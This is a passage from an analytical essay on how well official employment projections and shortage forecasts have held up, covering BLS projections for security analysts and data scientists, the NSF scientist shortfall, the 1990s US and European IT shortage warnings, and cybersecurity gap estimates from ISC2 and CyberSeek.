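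The employment counts are uncertain. Internet Security Alliance's *IT security employment soars to record high* reports figures from the government's household survey, which found 70,000 security analysts in 2015 and 89,000 in 2016. The 2016 figure is 11 percent below the base BLS used for its projections. The 27 percent rise in one year is also suspiciously large, probably partly because the sample included few security analysts.

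The employer survey has a different weakness. The answers behind the 2019 figure were on average about 15 months old, so in an occupation growing by 7 percent a year the figure could be about 9 percent too low. The method BLS adopted in 2021 may have removed some of this lag, adding to recorded growth. Even if it removed all of the lag, employment would still have grown by 28 percent between 2019 and 2024, instead of the recorded 40 percent. That is nearly as much growth in five years as BLS had projected for ten.

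Extending the 2012–16 trend would have predicted the number of information security analysts in 2025 better than BLS did. Employment grew by 7.4 percent a year over that period, and continued growth at that rate would have produced 190,500 jobs in 2025, which is within 2 percent of the actual number. BLS's 2016–26 projection implies about 125,000. This supports Bishop and Carter's advice to assume that staffing trends continue, but the 2012–19 trend is less accurate. It gives 211,000 jobs in 2025, which is 9 percent too high, and 290,000 in 2029. If growth slows as BLS now expects, there will be about 208,000 jobs in 2029. The trend would then be 39 percent too high, and BLS's earlier projection of 171,900 would be 17 percent too low.

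People who plan training often use projected openings instead of projected growth, and such errors affect openings less. BLS projects 14,100 openings a year for 2025–35, of which about 4,100 are new jobs and the rest are replacements. If the occupation instead added 10,100 jobs a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, there would be about 20,000 annual openings. BLS would have underestimated new jobs by 60 percent but openings by 30 percent.

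Local planners may see quite different figures. States prepare their own projections, using BLS's national ones as an input. *New York Employment Trends*, a page on the Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine site, shows projected growth for security analysts of 8 percent in New York for 2022–32 and 29 percent nationally for 2024–34. A college in New York could justify very different class sizes depending on which figure it used.

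### The pandemic scenarios

BLS normally publishes one figure for each occupation, without a range, but for the 2019–29 edition it added two scenarios for the lasting effects of the pandemic. The table applies the growth rates from BLS's *Projected percent change in employment, by selected IT and computer-related occupations, 2019–29* to the 2019 base of 131,000 security analysts.

| Scenario | Growth, 2019–29 | Jobs in 2029 |
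|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.2% | 171,900 |
| Moderate impact | 42.1% | 186,200 |
| Strong impact | 43.0% | 187,300 |

Employment had passed the baseline projection by 2024 and both other scenarios by 2025, four years before the target date of 2029. The highest projection will be right only if employment falls by about 3 percent by then.

The scenarios varied only what the pandemic might change. In both, BLS raised its figures for every computer occupation it listed, including web developers, whose projected growth went from 8 percent to about 19 percent. Neither scenario allowed for BLS having misjudged demand for security staff for reasons unrelated to the pandemic, as it had in earlier editions. The range was therefore only 12 percentage points wide, although the 2012–22 projection had missed actual growth by more than 70 points.

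A range based on past errors would have been more useful. Alpert and Auyer found a mean error of about 20 percent for occupations with between 100,000 and 300,000 workers. An error of that size in either direction around the baseline of 171,900 gives a range of 143,000 to 215,000 for 2029, which includes the 2025 level. Since 20 percent is only the average error, many occupations would still fall outside such a range, and a planner who needed more certainty would need a wider one.

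### Data scientists

No official projection for data scientists existed before they had an occupational code. BLS's 2016–26 projections divided mathematical work into four occupations: actuaries, mathematicians, operations research analysts and statisticians. Survey staff had to classify data scientists under one of these, a computer occupation or a residual category. BLS's *Projected percent change, by selected computer and mathematical occupations, 2019–29* puts data scientists in a transitional category with the mathematical occupations that had no code of their own. Later editions list data scientists separately.

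| Edition | Category | Jobs in base year | Projected jobs | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | Statisticians, the nearest large occupation | 37,200 | 49,800 | 33.8% |
| 2019–29 | Data scientists and other mathematical occupations | about 35,000 | about 46,000 | 30.9% |
| 2024–34 | Data scientists | 245,900 | 328,300 | 33.5% |

BioSpace's *Data Scientist Fourth Fastest-Growing U.S. Job, Says BLS* gives the figures for 2024–34, and 245,900 is also the latest actual level in the table. For 2025–35, BLS projects growth of 34.6 percent. The projected rate has hardly changed, although the category is now about seven times as large as the one in the 2019–29 edition.

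The figure of 35,000 is an estimate made by subtraction. Zilberman and Ice put total employment in mathematical occupations at 211,700 jobs in 2019. Operations research analysts, statisticians and mathematicians had a combined 154,300 jobs in 2016. Actuaries probably had a little over 20,000, since BLS expected growth of 22.5 percent to add about 5,000 jobs. If those four occupations were about the same size in 2019, roughly 35,000 jobs remain for the transitional category, which also included people who were not data scientists.

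By these figures, the occupation grew sevenfold in five years, about 48 percent a year. By 2024 there were more data scientists than there had been people in all mathematical occupations in 2019. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain this growth. At least half of the survey answers behind the 2019 figure predated the new classification, so many people who already worked as data scientists were still counted under other codes.

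The same problem affects the most dramatic comparison of projected and actual growth for this occupation. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) compares growth of 553 percent in data scientist jobs with a BLS projection of 23 percent. BLS had made no data scientist projection for any decade that had ended by then, so the 23 percent must be for an older category. It does not match the 33.8 percent that BLS projected for statisticians in both the 2014–24 and 2016–26 editions.

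The size of the increase also suggests that the older category was small. Growth of 553 percent means the final count was about 6.5 times the first. Heppner wrote in September 2024, when the latest count was probably below the 245,900 that BLS later reported for that year, so the starting count was probably below 38,000. Heppner's figure therefore seems to combine new jobs with existing jobs that moved to the new code.

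The share of the increase that is reclassification depends on how fast the work itself grew, which nobody measured. The table below is calculated back from the 245,900 data scientists in 2024. For each assumed growth rate, it shows how many people must already have been doing the work in 2019 and how many of them were not among the 35,000 in the transitional category.

| Assumed real growth per year | Data scientists in 2019 | Under other codes in 2019 | Reclassification as a share of recorded growth |
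|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 | 118,000 | 56% |
| 20% | 99,000 | 64,000 | 30% |
| 30% | 66,000 | 31,000 | 15% |

Employment of security analysts, which boomed over the same years, grew by about 9 percent a year at its fastest. Data science probably grew faster, but 30 percent a year for five years would be extraordinary. Real growth of 10 to 20 percent a year seems more likely, in which case reclassification would account for between about a third and just over half of the recorded increase. This estimate is rough but plausible, because there were 1.47 million software developers and testers in 2019, and reclassifying 4 percent of them would have supplied nearly all of the 64,000 people in the middle row.

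BLS still underestimated growth under any of these assumptions. Even if real growth was only 10 percent a year and BLS had known about all 153,000 data scientists in 2019, its projected growth of 30.9 percent would have given 200,000 by 2029, but there were already 245,900 by 2024. Heppner also argued that there had been early signs of the demand. Allowing for reclassification does make the error much smaller than a comparison of 553 percent with 23 percent suggests.

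Only the new jobs in this increase required training more people, because the reclassified jobs were already filled. A government that treated the whole increase of 211,000 as new demand and funded that many university places could have trained about twice as many people as employers had jobs for.

### Computer programmers and other declining jobs

BLS also projected too little growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. It projected 4.50 million jobs for 2022 and, in the next edition, 4.60 million for 2024, but the group already had 4.85 million in 2019.

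Employment of computer programmers, by contrast, fell from 731,000 in 2000, by Alpert and Auyer's count, to 213,900 in 2019. Yet in 2013 BLS expected every computer and mathematical occupation, including programmers, to grow over the decade to 2022. Two years later it projected an 8.0 percent decline in programmers for 2014–24, reasoning that employers could easily send the work to countries with lower wages. Its 2019–29 projections showed a 9.4 percent decline. A college that followed each edition would have planned for more programmers in 2013 and fewer in 2015.

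Reclassification complicates this case too, because programmers and software developers do overlapping work, and an employer who changes a job title can move someone from a shrinking occupation to a growing one. The fall of 71 percent since 2000 therefore overstates how much programming work disappeared, just as the rise in data scientists overstates how much data science was new. A combined forecast for programmers and developers would avoid most of this problem, but it would give little help in deciding which of the two to train.

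Employment of desktop publishers was projected to grow 74 percent but grew only 5 percent, a clearer example of too much optimism about a young technical job. BLS has also been slow to project decline in larger occupations outside computing. In the 2012–22 edition, it expected 434,700 more retail salespeople and 307,800 more secretaries and administrative assistants. Heppner found that retail sales employment began to fall after 2014, and that BLS had expected the long decline in secretarial work to level off. Overall, Heppner concluded that BLS often gets the direction right but underestimates by a factor of two to three how much the mix of jobs will change.

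Heppner recommended that BLS publish ranges, show past trends next to its projections, and give strong reasons whenever it departs from a trend. The last recommendation would have helped with security analysts, whose numbers kept rising while BLS cut its projection, but less with data scientists, whose new occupation code had no past trend.

### How BLS treats AI in its projections for 2035

In its August 2026 edition, BLS projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. AI raises the projections for some occupations and lowers them for others. BLS expects it to create work for data scientists and for computer and information research scientists, whose numbers it projects will rise by 21.8 percent. It also expects AI to help add 120,400 jobs in the industry that runs data centres and hosts websites. But it expects automation,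 including AI, to reduce demand for office and administrative staff, a group it projects will lose 752,100 jobs.

For all of these figures, BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance in line with historical experience. BLS admits in its technical note that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". According to the note, if AI made workers in every industry 20 percent more productive than BLS expects, projected output would be 20 percent higher but the projected number of jobs would stay the same, because the model assumes full employment. Projected employment would change only if productivity rose faster in some industries than in others. BLS could include such differences in its model, but says it has no data to estimate them.

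BLS assumes that AI will not cause mass unemployment, so its total cannot be used as evidence for that claim. Someone planning the supply of a particular skill needs to know how AI will change each occupation's share of the jobs in an industry, which BLS addresses by researching individual occupations. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, its staff use outside research and interviews with experts to decide which tasks and occupations to study first. They have considered language models, image and video generators, and AI agents. Most of the resulting adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business administration, sales, office work and legal services. BLS makes them conservatively, where it finds convincing evidence of a change.

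BLS defends this approach by arguing that technology has usually changed occupations gradually. Most jobs combine many tasks, and employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. A technology may also change what people in an occupation do without changing how many of them employers need. BLS's record gives some support for caution, since it once overestimated how much bar-code readers would limit the number of cashiers. Larger adjustments without data could easily make the projections worse. Because BLS updates its projections every year, it can also correct a mistake long before the target date.

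The same record also contains strong evidence against caution. Most of the error in the projections for 2000 came from staffing patterns, which forecasters usually expected to change less than they did. Gradual growth can also cause large errors in a ten-year projection. Employment of security analysts never boomed suddenly, but it grew by 5 to 10 percent a year, which was enough to make BLS's projection for 2022 more than a third too low. Revising projections every year helps a college that can adjust its intake annually, but is less useful for students who have already begun a four-year degree.

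Much therefore depends on whether employers will adopt AI as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies. BLS infers from past cases that they will, and does not separately estimate how fast they are adopting AI now. Alongside the 2026 projections, it introduced categories that compare occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. The observed measure could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on adoption. But exposure alone does not show whether an occupation will grow or shrink, because AI can increase both the amount of work to do and the amount each person gets done.

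The number of security analyst jobs equals the total amount of security work divided by the amount each analyst does. BLS projects 21 percent more of these jobs by 2035. If AI lets each analyst do 30 percent more work, total work must grow by 57 percent for that projection to be right. If AI lets each analyst do twice as much, total work must grow by 142 percent. If total work grows by only 21 percent while each analyst does 30 percent more, the number of jobs falls by 7 percent, to about 180,000.

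BLS has recently become less optimistic about information security analysts. In the 2024–34 edition it projected 234,900 jobs for 2034. A year later it projected 233,400 for 2035, although the occupation had gained 10,100 jobs in the meantime. Its handbook entry does not explain the cut, and mentions AI only as a reason employers will need more analysts. BLS may now expect AI to do some of the analysts' work, or it may expect slower growth in the industries that employ them. The difference matters for training, because employers might need people with different skills in the first case, but would need fewer people with the same skills in the second.

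## Government reports that predicted shortages of scientists and IT workers

BLS projects how many jobs there will be, but not whether enough people will be available to fill them. Other government bodies have tried to predict this by also estimating supply. In 1987 the US National Science Foundation projected a shortfall of scientists and engineers. In 1997 the US Commerce Department warned of a shortage of information technology (IT) workers, and from about 2012 the European Commission forecast one for the European Union. In both American cases, the main complaint five years later was that there were too few jobs. The European forecasts are harder to judge because nobody could count the jobs they described.

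### Scientists and engineers

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, began its study in 1984 at the request of the White House, and a policy division under Peter House did the work. Wells (1992) told Congress in *NSF Review* that the division published the study in April 1987 and sent it to more than 2,000 people. Wells spoke for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office. The study projected a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in the natural sciences and engineering between 1985 and 2010. Later versions covered other periods, and the figure that became famous was 675,000 by 2006.

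*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) describes how House calculated the shortfall. The number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. House assumed that the share earning science and engineering degrees would stay at its historical 4 to 5 percent, so the number of graduates would fall too. House used the record number of graduates in 1984–86 as a stand-in for future demand, subtracted each year's projected number of graduates from it, and added up the differences.

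Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record was 200,000 degrees a year and the smaller population reduced the number awarded to 160,000. The shortfall would be 40,000 a year, or 800,000 over 20 years. It would still be 800,000 if employers wanted only 120,000 graduates a year, because the calculation does not include employer demand.

The figure changed as people repeated it. In 1990, the American Association of Engineering Societies traced one chain of quotations. In *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, Marr transcribes it from the record of a congressional hearing.

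| Where it appeared | Figure |
|---|---|
| NSF working drafts | Shortfall of 540,000 by 2000 and 675,000 by 2006 |
| Interim report of a task force set up by Congress, 1988 | Shortfall of up to 560,000 by 2010 |
| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | Shortfall of 560,000 by 2000 |
| Press release by the Women's College Coalition, 1989 | Net shortfall of about 750,000 by 2000 |
| Local newspaper in Frederick, Maryland, 1990 | Shortage of 750,000 by 2000 |

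The newspaper's figure for 2000 was 39 percent higher than NSF's, and the newspaper called it a "shortage" instead of a "shortfall". NSF used "shortfall" for any difference between a historical or expected number and a later one, so there could be a shortfall even if every job was filled.

The forecast became an argument for higher spending on science. A 1990 law on mathematics, science and engineering education cited the shortage as a justification. Mervis reported in *Bloch Fleshes Out Long-term NSF Budget* that the Reagan administration also wanted to double NSF's budget, to $3.2 billion by 1992. House and a colleague later wrote in a book that the shortfall argument had "helped to justify" this proposal.

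The predicted shortage should have begun in the late 1980s. At a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on the forecast in April 1992, expert witnesses said that the shortage had never appeared and that many fields had a surplus, according to *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992). Teitelbaum, of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, also describes a growing surplus of scientists and engineers in those years.

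House told the subcommittee that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never meant to forecast actual supply and demand. BLS similarly defends its projections by saying that they depend on assumptions, but it does at least model demand. House's defence is also hard to reconcile with the book, which boasted that "675,000" had featured in countless speeches and that most analysts had found the projection reasonable. Walter Massey, NSF's director in 1992, conceded that others had used the figure "well beyond its limited utility".

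Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had identified the main fault years earlier, in 1985, when it concluded that population trends would not control the supply of scientists because students and workers respond to the job market. According to Teitelbaum, NSF's own workforce experts were also sceptical. NSF circulated the study with little or no outside review. It gave Congress the names of nine reviewers, seven of them from outside the agency. Eight told GAO they had given no formal comments and the ninth could not remember, and NSF officials explained that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

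### IT workers in the United States

In February 1997, the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a trade association, reported that about 190,000 IT jobs were unfilled for lack of qualified workers. That September, the Commerce Department's Office of Technology Policy published *America's New Deficit: The Shortage of Information Technology Workers*.

Commerce took its estimate of demand from BLS, which projected 820,000 new jobs for programmers, systems analysts, and computer scientists and engineers between 1994 and 2005. Employers would also need 227,000 people to replace those who left, for a total of about 95,000 a year. For supply, Commerce used the 24,553 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences that universities awarded in 1994. By this comparison, the country seemed to be training about a quarter of the people it needed.

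The government responded with training and visas. In January 1998 the Clinton administration announced money for computer training at a meeting co-sponsored by Commerce and ITAA, according to SSTI's *Federal Government Announces New Plans to Support IT Worker Development*. ITAA released a second survey the same day, with an estimate of 346,000 vacancies. Later that year Congress approved a three-year increase in the limit on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. It also imposed a $500 fee on employers for each petition, mostly to pay for training and education. The next Congress raised both the limit and the fee, according to Levine's *An Information Technology Labor Shortage* (2001).

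For a few years demand grew even faster than Commerce had expected. BLS's projection implied about 75,000 new jobs a year. According to the household survey figures Levine gives, employment in these occupations rose from 1.47 million in 1994 to 2.23 million in 1999, or about 154,000 a year. The annual number of computer science bachelor's degrees barely changed, so employers must have found most of these workers elsewhere.

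*An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes* (Sargent, 2004) reports that the number of professional IT jobs fell by 5.0 percent between 2000 and 2002, compared with 1.7 percent for all jobs. The number of programmer jobs fell by 13.8 percent. Unemployment reached record highs of 6.1 percent for programmers and 5.0 percent for systems analysts and computer scientists. Sargent worked in the same Commerce office that had published the shortage report. In FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a BLS data series, the number of full-time employees in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 3.05 million in 2000 to 2.78 million in 2002 and did not pass its 2000 level until 2007.

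GAO reviewed the evidence before Congress first raised the visa limit, and its *Information Technology* (1998) criticised Commerce for counting only computer science graduates as a source of workers. Only 25 percent of people in computer jobs in 1993 had a degree in computer and information science. The rest had studied business, engineering, psychology and other subjects. If new recruits had the same mix of backgrounds, filling 95,000 jobs would take about 24,000 people with computer science degrees, almost exactly the number Commerce had counted. The match is partly a coincidence, because nearly half of new computer science graduates went into other work. But a gap of 70,000 between jobs and degrees was normal for this labour market. GAO's *Information Technology Workers* (1998) found that IT employment had grown by nearly 90,000 a year since 1987, while universities awarded about 27,000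 bachelor's degrees a year in IT subjects for most of that time.

ITAA's first survey was weak evidence too. Of the 2,000 companies surveyed, 271 replied, a response rate of 14 percent. GAO wanted at least 75 percent, which Commerce called "unrealistic", according to SSTI. Companies that were struggling to hire had more reason to reply. If the companies that did not reply had half as many vacancies on average as those that did, the estimate of 190,000 vacancies would fall to about 108,000.

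Some of the vacancies probably came from normal turnover, and the National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) points out that slow hiring increases the number of vacancies. If an occupation has 2 million jobs, a fifth of them fall vacant each year, and each takes four months to fill, about 133,000 jobs will be vacant at any time, even though employers eventually fill all of them.

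The evidence on pay was mixed. Commerce cited surveys in which salaries for network professionals rose 7.4 percent in a year. GAO replied that earnings in computer occupations had risen no faster than in other professions between 1983 and 1997, and that starting salaries for IT graduates, adjusted for inflation, were only slightly higher in 1997 than in 1989.

GAO did not rule out a shortage, and the case for one was stronger than it had been for scientists. Unemployment among IT workers was 1.3 percent in 1997, compared with 4.7 percent for all workers. The CRA, an association of computing researchers, argued that no statistically valid study had refuted the shortage, and the National Research Council later agreed that the market had been tight. Commerce mistakenly presented a tight market during a boom as a lasting shortage. In its reply to GAO, the department said it had never concluded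 that a shortage existed, although the title of its report referred to one.

### ICT workers in Europe

The European Commission issued several forecasts for information and communications technology (ICT). In 2012 it expected a gap of as many as 700,000 ICT professionals by 2015, HRZone reported, citing the market research firm IDC. In April 2015 Commissioner Andrus Ansip warned of a shortage of more than 800,000 by 2020, according to BetaNews' *Europe faces shortage of 800,000 IT workers by 2020* (2015). By June the Commission's figure was 825,000, according to CIO's *EU faces IT staff shortfall of 825,000, redoubles training* (2015). In December the research firm empirica put the shortage at 756,000. *Digital skills in the EU labour market* (Kiss, 2017), a European Parliament briefing, repeated that number.

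*For Europe, a potential of more than 750,000 new ICT jobs* (2015), a summary of empirica's work, reports a projection that Europe would gain more than 670,000 ICT jobs by 2020 and "could absorb" another 756,000 workers if they were available. The 756,000 figure is the difference between the growth that employers might want and the growth that supply would allow. If employers had wanted 10 percent less than the full growth of about 1.43 million jobs, the shortage would have been 19 percent smaller.

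Kiss described the 756,000 as possible "unfilled jobs" in the ICT sector. That changes the figure's meaning in two ways, because many ICT workers work in banks, hospitals and other industries, and a job that a company would create if it could find someone is not yet a vacancy.

The forecasts supported a large training effort. According to *Information Technologies and Labour Market Disruptions*, the Commission's president launched a "Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs" in March 2013, and the "e-Skills for Jobs" campaign followed in 2014. Four more countries joined the training programme in June 2015.

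Vacancy counts from 2020 could not confirm or refute empirica's figure, because a company that has given up on expanding doesn't advertise the jobs it would have created. Employment figures are the next best evidence. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that the number of ICT professionals grew by 29 percent between 2006 and 2018. This confirms that demand was growing, but employment could have grown just as fast without a shortage. Cedefop also defines the workforce differently from the Commission. Its figures imply that there were about 3.6 million ICT professionals in 2018, while the Commission had counted 4.7 million ICT practitioners in 2012, a difference larger than the whole predicted shortage.

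The clearest sign of the forecasts' weakness is that the forecasters themselves cut the figure for 2020 by 8 percent between June and December 2015. Empirica's working paper, *e-Skills in Europe*, also noted that the number of ICT students was now increasing, so supply was already responding. The forecasts are therefore poor evidence of how many ICT workers European employers lacked, although this doesn't prove that employers had all the ICT workers they wanted.

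### How supply adjusts

In the American cases, the forecasters compared demand with the number of people graduating in one subject. But new graduates are a small part of supply, less than 8 percent of all scientists and engineers according to a 1985 draft by Myles Boylan in the NSF hearing record. Boylan compared two official counts for 1982. NSF counted 3.25 million scientists and engineers, largely by their training and how they described themselves, while BLS counted 1.87 million by their jobs. The difference of about 1.4 million is twice the shortfall NSF predicted. Not all of these people could or would have returned to science, but employers had a large pool to draw on if they raised pay or offered training.

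NSF's analysts argued that pay would not solve the problem, because past changes in starting salaries had correlated only weakly with the number of graduates. Someone at NSF objected, in a note written on a 1988 memo by House, that if school preparation in science had been getting worse during those years, the number of graduates might have fallen without the higher salaries. In that case, pay would have had a real effect despite the weak correlation.

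Workers who change fields can respond to a shortage within months, but students need years. The economist Richard Freeman studied the resulting cycle among engineers in the 1970s using a cobweb model, in which students choose a subject based on current salaries and graduate about four years later. If many choose engineering during a boom, they enter the job market together, salaries fall, and fewer students choose it next time.

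Take an invented occupation in which *w* is the starting salary in thousands of dollars:

Graduates hired = 20,000 − 200*w*

Graduates available = 5,000 + 100 × (*w* four years earlier)

At a salary of $50,000, universities produce 10,000 graduates a year and employers hire all of them. Then a boom makes employers want 6,000 more a year at any salary. The table shows what happens if the boom lasts and if it ends before the first new students graduate.

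| Year | Graduates, boom lasts | Salary | Graduates, boom ends | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $80,000 | 10,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | 13,000 | $65,000 | 13,000 | $35,000 |
| 8 | 11,500 | $72,500 | 8,500 | $57,500 |

In year 0 the number of graduates is fixed, so employers bid the salary up to $80,000. This attracts more students, and 13,000 graduate in year 4. If the boom has lasted, their salary is $65,000, which attracts fewer students. The swings in salary and graduate numbers then shrink until the occupation settles at 12,000 graduates and a salary of $70,000. If the boom has ended, all 13,000 graduates can find work only if the salary falls to $35,000. That discourages so many students that by year 8 employers are short of graduates again and pay rises above its old level.

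An analyst who measured the shortage in year 0 at the old salary would find that employers wanted 16,000 graduates but could get only 10,000. That gap of 6,000 is three times the increase of 2,000 that the occupation needs in the long run. If the government recruited enough students to close the gap, 16,000 would graduate in year 4. Their salary would be $50,000 if the boom had lasted and $20,000 if it had ended.

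American computing in the 1990s followed part of this pattern. Brotherton's *On the Technology Job Market* reports that the number of new computer science majors rose steadily from 1995 to 2000 and dipped in 2001 and 2002. Students who started four-year degrees in 2000 graduated in 2004, when full-time employment in computer and mathematical occupations was 8 percent lower than when they enrolled.

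Pay did not fall as it does in the model. Sargent found that average salaries rose in every professional IT occupation between 2000 and 2002, while unemployment reached record levels. Employers seem to have hired fewer people instead of offering lower pay. Boylan's draft suggests they did so because a large change in starting pay would force a company to change the pay of more senior staff too. Students may also look further ahead than they do in the model, which would dampen the cycle, but looking ahead is harder when training takes longer. Teitelbaum puts the time from a first degree to an independent career in the biosciences at 10 to 12 years, so a student who responds to a shortage today would have to predict the job market more than a decade ahead.

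### Could the warnings have prevented the shortages?

A shortage forecast can be useful without coming true. If a government warns that it will lack engineers and more students then choose engineering, the shortage may never appear, and critics will say the forecast was wrong. GAO accepted that Commerce had meant its report to prompt this kind of action. This defence is reasonable in principle, but people could use it to excuse any predicted shortage that never appeared.

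When a predicted shortage doesn't occur, checking demand and supply separately can help show whether the warning prevented it or the forecast was wrong. A warning can lead more people to train, but it gives employers little reason to want fewer workers. Suppose a forecaster expects demand for 100,000 workers and a supply of 90,000. If supply rises to 100,000 after the warning and employers hire them all without cutting pay, the warning may have worked. If supply stays at 90,000 and employers still have no trouble hiring, the forecaster overestimated demand.

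NSF published its study in 1987 and expected the shortage to begin in the late 1980s. A student who chose engineering because of the study would not have graduated until about 1991, too late to prevent the shortage. If the warning had worked, supply and demand should also have been close to balanced, but witnesses in 1992 described a surplus in many fields.

Commerce has a better case, because IT employment did grow rapidly after its report. But IT employment had already been growing by about 132,000 a year between 1994 and 1997. The largest increase of the decade, 222,000, came between 1997 and 1998, and Congress did not raise the limit on visas for foreign workers until the budget law for fiscal 1999, which began in October 1998. The higher limit may well have helped employers expand after that, but it cannot explain how they had hired so many people before. The unemployment of 2002 came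 from a fall in demand that neither Commerce nor BLS had foreseen.

For Europe, empirica's baseline could help test whether the training campaigns worked. If they did, ICT employment should have grown by clearly more than 670,000 by 2020, and by more in countries that expanded training than in similar countries that did not. Rapid growth in both employment and pay would suggest that employers still could not find enough people, while slow growth in both would suggest that demand had been overestimated.

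Such tests are much easier if, before anyone acts, the forecaster publishes its demand forecast, the supply it expects without new policies, and how it expects pay to change. If it publishes only a single number for the shortage, readers can't tell which part was wrong.

### Who benefits from a shortage estimate

NSF had an interest in a high shortage figure because it was asking Congress for money. Its chief lobbyist, Raymond Bye, denied that the agency had ever tied a budget request to the shortage, but admitted that the figure "probably was useful". Allan Bromley, President Bush's science adviser, doubted the size of the shortage and was not surprised that NSF had used it: "A smart administrator uses whatever is at hand to make his case." He worried more that students would choose subjects because of the forecast and cause "oscillations" in the number of scientists.

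ITAA's members employed IT workers and stood to gain from a larger supply of them. Levine notes that the dispute was partly about whether companies lacked workers in general or only young ones they could hire at entry-level pay. The Office of Technology Policy, whose job was to work with the private sector on technology policy, led the government's work with ITAA. The European Commission used its forecasts to promote its own training programme.

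Critics had interests too. Some engineering societies told Commerce that the IT shortage was exaggerated, and their members would have faced more competition from foreign workers. Forecasters can also be wrong without having a stake in the answer. BLS made large errors in the same years, and it wasn't asking for any of the money. Interests have more effect on which figures stay in use than on whether forecasts are wrong. A high estimate helps an agency or trade association immediately, while a mistake hurts graduates years later, when they cannot find work in their field. Teitelbaum found that officials and advocates were again warning of a lack of scientists and engineers in 2002, ten years after the NSF hearing and in the middle of an economic downturn.

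Teitelbaum also warned that such claims could become self-fulfilling. If a government responds by adding workers to a field that already has too many, careers in it become less attractive and talented students choose medicine, law or business. The government may then see falling enrolment as proof of the shortage.

NSF's advisers and staff suggested a partial remedy. Janet Norwood, who ran BLS, told an NSF advisory panel in January 1991 that NSF should keep data collection separate from policy analysis. A month later, an internal NSF comment warned against having "a single group both making the projections" and using them to argue for a policy, which House's division had done.

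## Cybersecurity shortage figures from surveys and job advertisements

Governments that want more cybersecurity training usually quote one of three figures, given here for around 2024. ISC2, an association of security professionals, surveyed its field about how many more people employers needed and estimated 4.8 million worldwide. CyberSeek, an online tool backed by the US government, counted 514,000 job advertisements in the United States. The UK government compared the number of people entering the field each year with the number it thought employers required, and estimated a shortfall of 3,800 people. These figures differ only partly because they cover different places.

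### How ISC2 calculates its workforce gap

In April and May 2024, ISC2 surveyed 15,852 people responsible for security at their workplaces. According to ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), the world had 5,468,173 cybersecurity workers and a workforce gap of 4,763,963. The report gives this formula:

Gap = (workers wanted over the next 12 months − current workers) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

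ISC2 estimates the terms for the United States first. It combines the number of security staff that respondents report with official counts of American businesses of each size. It also uses adjusted figures from outside sources, including BLS, and extrapolations from its own results in earlier years.

Suppose a country has 10,000 companies with 100 to 499 employees, and survey respondents at these companies report having three security staff on average and needing five. Multiplying the shortfall of two by 10,000 companies gives a gap of 20,000 workers. But the sample cannot include companies where nobody is responsible for security. If half of the 10,000 companies have no security staff and want none, the true gap is 10,000. ISC2 treats its method as proprietary and does not mention a correction for such companies in its published description.

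The American result then serves as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable count of their own. An error in it can therefore affect the seven-digit world total, which is much less certain than it looks. ISC2 also includes China and India in the gap but leaves them out of the workforce, so dividing the gap by the workforce, which gives 87 percent, does not show how much the world's security workforce needs to grow. Not every worker counted represents a full-time security job, since 34 percent of respondents spent less than half their week on security.

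The gap grew by 19 percent in 2024, from about 4.0 million, although 37 percent of respondents reported budget cuts and 25 percent reported layoffs in their security teams. Under ISC2's formula, layoffs can widen the gap. If an employer wants 15 people, has 12 and lays off two, its gap rises from three to five while two experienced people look for work. But layoffs cannot explain most of the increase, because ISC2's estimate of the worldwide workforce barely changed. Most of the increase must come from respondents wanting more staff, or from ISC2 expecting fewer people to join the field or more to leave.

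ISC2 warns that its workforce gap is not an estimate of job openings, but others have used it as one. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which the research institute RTI International wrote for the US statistical agency NCSES, lists ISC2's 2023 US gap of about 480,000 under "unfilled positions".

The next year's study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), had a record 16,029 respondents, but ISC2 published no estimate of the workforce gap. It explained that respondents now considered skills shortages more important than staff shortages. In 2024, 64 percent had already said that a lack of skills could do more harm than a lack of staff, yet ISC2 still published an estimate that year. Without a 2025 figure, readers cannot tell whether the gap has grown or shrunk from 4.8 million.

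### What CyberSeek counts

CyberSeek is a joint project of the labour data company Lightcast, the IT certification body CompTIA, and NICE, a cybersecurity education programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CyberSeek (2025) counted 514,359 US job advertisements between May 2024 and April 2025, both for dedicated security jobs and for "adjacent technical positions" that require a lot of security skill.

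The figure of 514,000 advertisements also covers a whole year, so it is far larger than the number of jobs open on any one day. If each advertisement stays up for six weeks, 514,000 a year means about 59,000 at a time. Counts that use other periods, websites and search terms are much lower. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment firm CyberSN, uses a database that removes duplicates. *Administrative Data Evaluation Report* (Hogan, Dominguez Garcia and Arbeit, 2024) gives the total for the National Labor Exchange, a job site that is run by employers and state agencies and also removes duplicates.

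| What was counted in the United States | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for security and adjacent jobs | Year to April 2025 | 514,359 | CyberSeek |
| Advertisements, duplicates removed | 2024 | 338,138 | CyberSN |
| LinkedIn results for "cyber security" | One day, February 2024 | 54,584 | NCSES |
| Openings for information security analysts on two job sites | May 2024 | 23,260 | NCSES |
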